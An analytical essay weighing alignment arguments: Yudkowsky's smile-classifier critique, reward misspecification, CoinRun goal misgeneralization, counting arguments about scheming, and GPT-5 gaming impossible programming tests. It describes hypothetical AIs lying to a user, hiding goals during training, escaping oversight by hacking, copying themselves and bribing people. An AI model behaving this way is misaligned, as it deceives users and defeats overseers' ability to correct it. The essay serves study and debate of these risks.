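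### From the tank story to an AI trained on smiles

In a 2008 chapter of the anthology *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky told the tank story to attack a proposal by Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced those machines' behaviour. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, so molecular pictures would certainly not fool it.

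Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that this confuses the ability to tell two things apart with the ability to classify them as we intend. A superintelligence could easily notice that a molecular smiley differs from a human face and still count both as smiles. Similarly, any program can detect that a photograph of a tank and a photograph of a forest are different files, but detecting that difference is not enough to identify tanks in new photographs.

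His argument starts from underspecification. An AI learns from labelled pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, and later encounters a molecular smiley, which its training never included. Every training picture fits both a concept of "smile" that includes this object and one that excludes it. How the AI generalises determines which concept it uses, and that may not be the one people want.

Many concepts can fit the same labelled examples. A row of three black or white pixels can form 2³ = 8 pictures, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles. After someone labels five of the pictures, 2³ = 8 of those ways still fit the labels, and any given unlabelled picture is a smile in four of them. There are 2^65,536 possible pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning depends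 almost entirely on inductive bias, because a learner without any would need a label for every possible picture.

He adds that people set the boundaries of some categories by making moral judgements as new cases arise. An AI could not learn from photographs of ancient Greeks, labelled living or dead, whether to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the question never influenced the labels.

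So far, the argument is about misclassification. The tank story doesn't show how a wrong category could become a powerful system's goal. The tank network sorted photographs and did nothing to produce cloudy days. A similar error could fill the galaxy with smiley faces only if several other things were also true.

The system would have to aim at whatever its classifier scores highly. Hibbard assumes this, because his design builds in the classifier's verdicts as values. The assumption is less likely to hold for a system that only receives those verdicts as rewards during training, since reward can shape behaviour without becoming what the system aims at. The classifier would also have to keep its mistakes while the rest of the system became more capable, and hard-wiring the classifier would ensure this too.

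The system would then have to find objects that the classifier misclassifies and that are worth making. Each object could score lower than a real smile, as long as the same resources could produce enough of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human smile scores 1 and a molecular smiley scores 0.6, but that the resources needed to make one person smile could produce a million molecular smileys. The system could use those resources to get a total score of either 1 or 600,000. Finally, people would have to be unable to stop the system.

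A 2017 robot experiment, described in Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, offers small-scale evidence for part of this step. A neural network learned to predict people's ratings of a simulated arm's movements, and its predictions served as the arm's reward. The arm learned to stop between the camera and the target, where it only looked as if it had reached the target. The system optimised a learned judgement and found a behaviour that the learned judgement rated too highly. But people who saw only the camera's view could have made the same mistake, so the fault may have been in their ratings and not in what the network learned from them.

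Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that optimising for a learned classifier's score would produce plans that cunningly pursue the classifier's apparent goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the model proposes enough plans, they expect the chosen one to exploit the classifier's quirks, for example by telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and there is no reason for it to give blackmail an extreme score.

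This is a good objection to assuming that every optimised classifier leads to scheming. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's example because molecular smileys, like the cleaning plan, score well for a bad reason, and choosing them involves no blackmail. The patients in the imagined hospital would still go without their operations. The smiley story adds a system with the power to carry out such a plan everywhere.

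Yudkowsky also makes an argument that does not depend on misclassification. Even if an AI learned exactly which facial expressions people call smiles, it would seem to work only while it was too weak to get smiles without pleasing people. With enough power, it could fix a face in a permanent smile and copy it. In 2004, Hibbard revised his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would help define happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that the AI could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who agree. The flaw is choosing smiles as a measure of welfare, so the boat race illustrates it better than the tank story does.

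### Does dataset bias correct itself while a wrong reward gets worse?

Branwen objects to the tank story partly because he thinks dataset bias tends to limit itself, while a wrong reward does more harm as algorithms improve. He argues that dataset bias limits itself because each mistake provides a counterexample for the next round of training, particularly in a system that keeps learning.

His claim about dataset bias is convincing if somebody notices each error, labels it correctly and retrains the system. The delivery robot that looks for brown tape leaves white-taped parcels on the floor, where its owners can photograph them and add them to its training examples. But some errors leave no such evidence. For example, a classifier might detect pneumothorax by looking for the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients who have the condition but no drain, the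 classifier flags 30 of them, and doctors check only the X-rays it flags (the numbers are invented). The doctors confirm those 30, and the hospital records the other 70 as healthy. If the hospital retrains the classifier on these records, most untreated cases will have the wrong label, so the classifier's earlier errors will make it rely more on the drain.

Corrective evidence can also arrive too late. Branwen gives the example of dogs that the Soviets trained to attack tanks in the Second World War. The dogs trained with Soviet tanks, and in battle they sought out those instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel's smell. Shah and colleagues produced a milder case with the agent that chopped down trees. It usually cleared the forest before it learned restraint, and it could recover only because a tree occasionally grew on empty land. When the researchers set the chance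 of regrowth to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and nothing it learned afterwards could bring them back.

Branwen claims only a tendency, so these exceptions don't refute the claim. They do suggest that dataset bias is least likely to be self-limiting where errors are hidden or irreversible, and those situations matter most in arguments about catastrophe.

The evidence for his claim about wrong rewards is mixed. More capable agents did worse by the designers' standard in only five of the nine cases Pan and colleagues studied, and the AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and cheating in language models.

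His further claim, that no amount of data can fix a wrong reward, holds only for more data of the same kind, such as more laps by the boat. Developers can also collect data about what people want and use it to change the reward, as Clark and Amodei suggested. If the people giving feedback have a misleading view, as with the robot arm, adding a second camera would help more than collecting more ratings of footage from the first.

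A sceptic could add that the boat's failure was at least as easy to notice as a classifier's, and that the designers could change the score once they saw it. On this view, wrong rewards are a self-limiting problem too. Branwen replies that such flaws look obvious only in hindsight, but that doesn't explain why designers would fail to notice a flaw once it occurs, only why they fail to predict it.

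A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that the delivery robot's correctly specified reward falls when it misses parcels, so training itself can push it towards a better rule. When the boat circled, its score rose, so training had nothing to correct, and people could detect the failure only by looking at something besides the score. That was easy in a boat race but harder with some simulated walking machines in the 1990s, which exploited a rounding error in the computer's arithmetic that, according to Branwen, the programmers didn't know existed. People who see only a language model's test score face the same difficulty.

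Real cases do not always show which fault was responsible. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Google did not explain why. Branwen suggests that the training photographs may have included too few Black people, or that the training formula may have counted this mistake as no worse than any other. More varied photographs would address the first fault, while the second would require a different formula. Branwen thinks, though he offers no count, that badly chosen formulas are far more common than serious dataset bias, because developers think about where their data comes from but seldom about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

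### Two systems that behave alike in training

The best-known examples do not show that a system would hide its goal. Shah and colleagues argue for this claim with a thought experiment about two very knowledgeable and intelligent AI systems, both trained with a correct score. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has some undesired goal, but it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, which would prevent it from achieving that goal, so it does the task well throughout training. Because the two systems behave identically, the score cannot favour either, and the designers do not know which one they have.

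The imagined case resembles CoinRun, where "get the coin" and "get to the end" also earned the same reward. But the goals coincided in CoinRun because of where the researchers had put the coin, and moving the coin separated them. In the imagined case, the goals coincide because of the system's own reasoning. More varied training would not separate them, since the deceptive system would behave well in every situation it took to be part of training. CoinRun therefore provides no evidence that a system would deliberately make its behaviour fit the reward, and Shah and colleagues assume the deceptive system's knowledge.

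They offer two more detailed scenarios, both hypothetical. In the first, an AI system learns to arrange the social life of a woman called Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually meets her friends in restaurants, so the system learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings wherever she prefers. When the pandemic begins, Alice asks for a video call. The system reminds her how much she has missed the curry at a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

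The unwanted goal in this story is a case of ordinary shortcut learning, applied to a diary. The lie also requires the system to understand what Alice wants, keep pursuing restaurants anyway and see that deceiving her will help. CoinRun makes the unwanted goal more believable but has no bearing on the lie. Shah and colleagues also use the story to show that many conditions never vary in training. The training period had no pandemic, but it also had no major world war, and clean water was cheap in rich countries. If many powerful systems relied on such conditions, a change in one condition could make a few systems fail, which would change conditions for the others and might cause further failures.

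In the second scenario, the system whose goal is to get people to click "merge" on its software learns from the internet that it is a neural network and that its overseers would shut it down for bad behaviour. Once it is confident that it will escape notice, it hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself there and steals billions of dollars. It uses the money to bribe people to click "merge", and it harasses anyone who tries to stop it. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" and do not expect it to happen as written, but they say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. That is a reason to investigate the risk, but not enough to estimate how likely it is.

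If the argument is right, developers have to look beyond behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest studying a model's internal computations, because a system that deceives people must in some sense represent that its actions are not what those people want. Another approach is to reward a second model for exposing flaws in the first model's actions. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model against a detector that monitors its internal computations could produce a model that deceives the detector as well.

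### Can counting goals show which one a system will learn?

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from two systems can't be used to predict which of them training would produce, and that inductive biases will usually make one much more likely. Some writers have tried to settle the question by counting the possible systems of each kind. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, sets out such an argument in a report on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while it pursues its own. According to this argument, a system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help it achieve that goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one unless something favours the alternative.

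Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. In their example, a network learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network trains on 992 problems, leaving 99,999,008 unseen. There are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to answer those, and only one is correct throughout. By this reasoning, the network will almost certainly be useless on new problems, but in practice it learns to add.

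Bad networks are possible. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who looked for networks that did almost perfectly in training but little better than chance on new data. Many of these lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time on new data. Ordinary training did not produce them, so its result is not a random choice from all the networks that fit the training data.

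Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing seems to favour one over another. The results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic puzzle, in which a random line is drawn across a circle with an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle has no correct value until somebody specifies how to draw the line. It is 1/3 if one chooses the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one chooses its midpoint.

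Critics of Belrose and Pope, including Evan Hubinger, replied that they should have counted programs instead of behaviours, because many different programs can produce the same behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 30 bits, each 0 or 1. Memorising the training examples takes up 28 bits and leaves 2 free, so 2² = 4 programs do it. A general rule takes up 10 bits and leaves 20 free, so 2²⁰, or about a million, programs do it. This count correctly predicts that the system will learn the rule. One reviewer of the post concluded that arguments from counting and arguments from simplicity are the same, because simpler rules leave more of the program free.

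However, the corrected count does not show that a wrong goal is likely. Suppose that in this example the intended goal takes up 10 bits and 100 wrong goals also fit the training data. If each wrong goal takes up 15 bits, about 3.3 million programs have a wrong goal, roughly three times as many as have the intended one. If each takes up 18 bits, only about 410,000 programs have a wrong goal, less than half as many as have the intended one. Nobody knows the real figures for an advanced system, and real networks may not favour simple programs in this exact way.

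In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that CoinRun agents trained with the coin in a random place in a few levels could have learned some strange rule that fitted only those levels, but they mostly learned to get the coin. Similarly, language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. An opponent answered that this does not settle what happens with more demanding goals, because most of the simple rules that fit the training data may still differ from what people want. Another reply was that a scheming system can pursue any goal at all by giving the right answers in training, but that this kind of planning is far beyond the CoinRun agents. So the two sides also disagree about what advanced systems will be able to do, and the CoinRun results cannot settle that.

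Belrose and Pope also make a more philosophical objection. A frog that snaps at flies can equally well be described as snapping at small black dots, and they think there is no hidden fact about which it is really after. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training likewise only has to produce systems that do the same. Their argument is reasonable while conditions stay the same. But a frog surrounded by drifting black specks would go hungry under either description, just as the CoinRun agent missed the coin whether or not it "really" wanted to reach the wall.

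"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Its criticism of the counting argument does not justify so low a figure, because refuting an argument for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. The essay also gives some positive reasons to doubt that scheming would arise. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply once it detected a chance to escape. But the essay discusses these reasons only briefly and does not measure how much they reduce the probability.

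*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the more moderate position that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train systems. A commenter objected that friendly minds would be a tiny share of the possible minds under almost any way of describing them. The reply was that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution easily produces animals with legs. The usual result of a selective process can therefore be a small share of the possibilities. This comparison is weaker for the case that Shah and colleagues describe. Evolution can select for legs because they affect how an animal moves, but the two systems in that case behave the same way throughout training, so selection by behaviour can't favour either one.

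### Showing that a failure can happen and showing how often it does

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The CoinRun example refutes the claim that an agent trained on a correct reward must learn the intended goal. It doesn't show how often agents learn a wrong goal, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples have the same limit.

Similarly, a list of accidents does not show how common such failures are. Suppose ten research groups report that their classifiers learned a shortcut. That would be half of the groups if 20 had trained classifiers, but one in a thousand if 10,000 had. Readers could not tell from the ten reports how many groups had trained classifiers, and groups whose classifiers worked would have had little reason to write about shortcuts.

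To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose the cases before they know the results. Shah and colleagues propose changing fixed features of training one at a time, which would meet this requirement if researchers picked the features at random. A small study would leave much uncertainty. If none of 20 features led to a wrong goal, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, since a 14% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Shah and colleagues also want to know how the rate changes as models get larger, because a rate measured in small agents may not apply to advanced ones.

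Most of the percentages in earlier experiments come from tests built to reveal a failure. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of programming tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. Its users would see it cheat at that rate only if all their tasks were impossible too.

A small chance of failure in each system can add up to a large chance that at least one fails. If developers released 300 systems and each had an independent 1% chance of acquiring a dangerous goal, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Whether this matters depends on what one such system could do before people stopped it. The calculation therefore makes the premise about catastrophe more important but provides no evidence for it.

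Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if developers train future AIs by methods like today's, the AIs will have preferences very different from ours and will eventually kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they support this with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence, and do not offer a theory that data could prove wrong. Adding CoinRun to their case would only partly answer the objection, because CoinRun shows that training can produce an unintended goal, while their thesis is about what training will produce in systems far more capable than any game-playing agent.

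### Choosing an example for a claim

Writers can usually find a better example for a particular claim than the most famous one, but that example will still need a caveat.

| Claim | Suitable example | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out test can miss a rule based on a coincidence | Dietterich's insect classifier | He described it from memory and gave no accuracy figures |
| Such a rule can fail when a system moves to a new place | Pneumonia classifier | The hospitals may also have differed in other ways |
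| Explanations can help people notice a bad rule | Husky classifier | The researchers planted the flaw and tested only 27 students |
| A score that usually reflects the aim can reward something else | Boat-racing agent | The failure was harmless and easy to see, and OpenAI did not report how many agents learned it |
| More capable agents can exploit a flawed reward more | Pan and colleagues' simulations | The researchers planted the flaws, and the true reward fell in only five of nine cases |
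| A system can game a test even when it has clear instructions | Language models on impossible programming tasks | Cheating rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt |
| A correct reward can produce a wrong goal | CoinRun agent | The researchers fixed the coin's position, and a few varied levels greatly reduced the failure |
| This can happen without anyone planning it | Agent that followed its partner | Its developers also trained it to predict the partner's position |

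A writer can still use the tank story to explain how a test misleads, if they call it a legend. The argument by Shah and colleagues is more relevant than any example in the table to the claim that a capable system would hide its goal, but a writer should present it as a thought experiment. The same applies to their hacker scenario and the claim about catastrophe. Putting either one right after the boat race or CoinRun, without saying how far the evidence goes, would make it seem better supported than it is.
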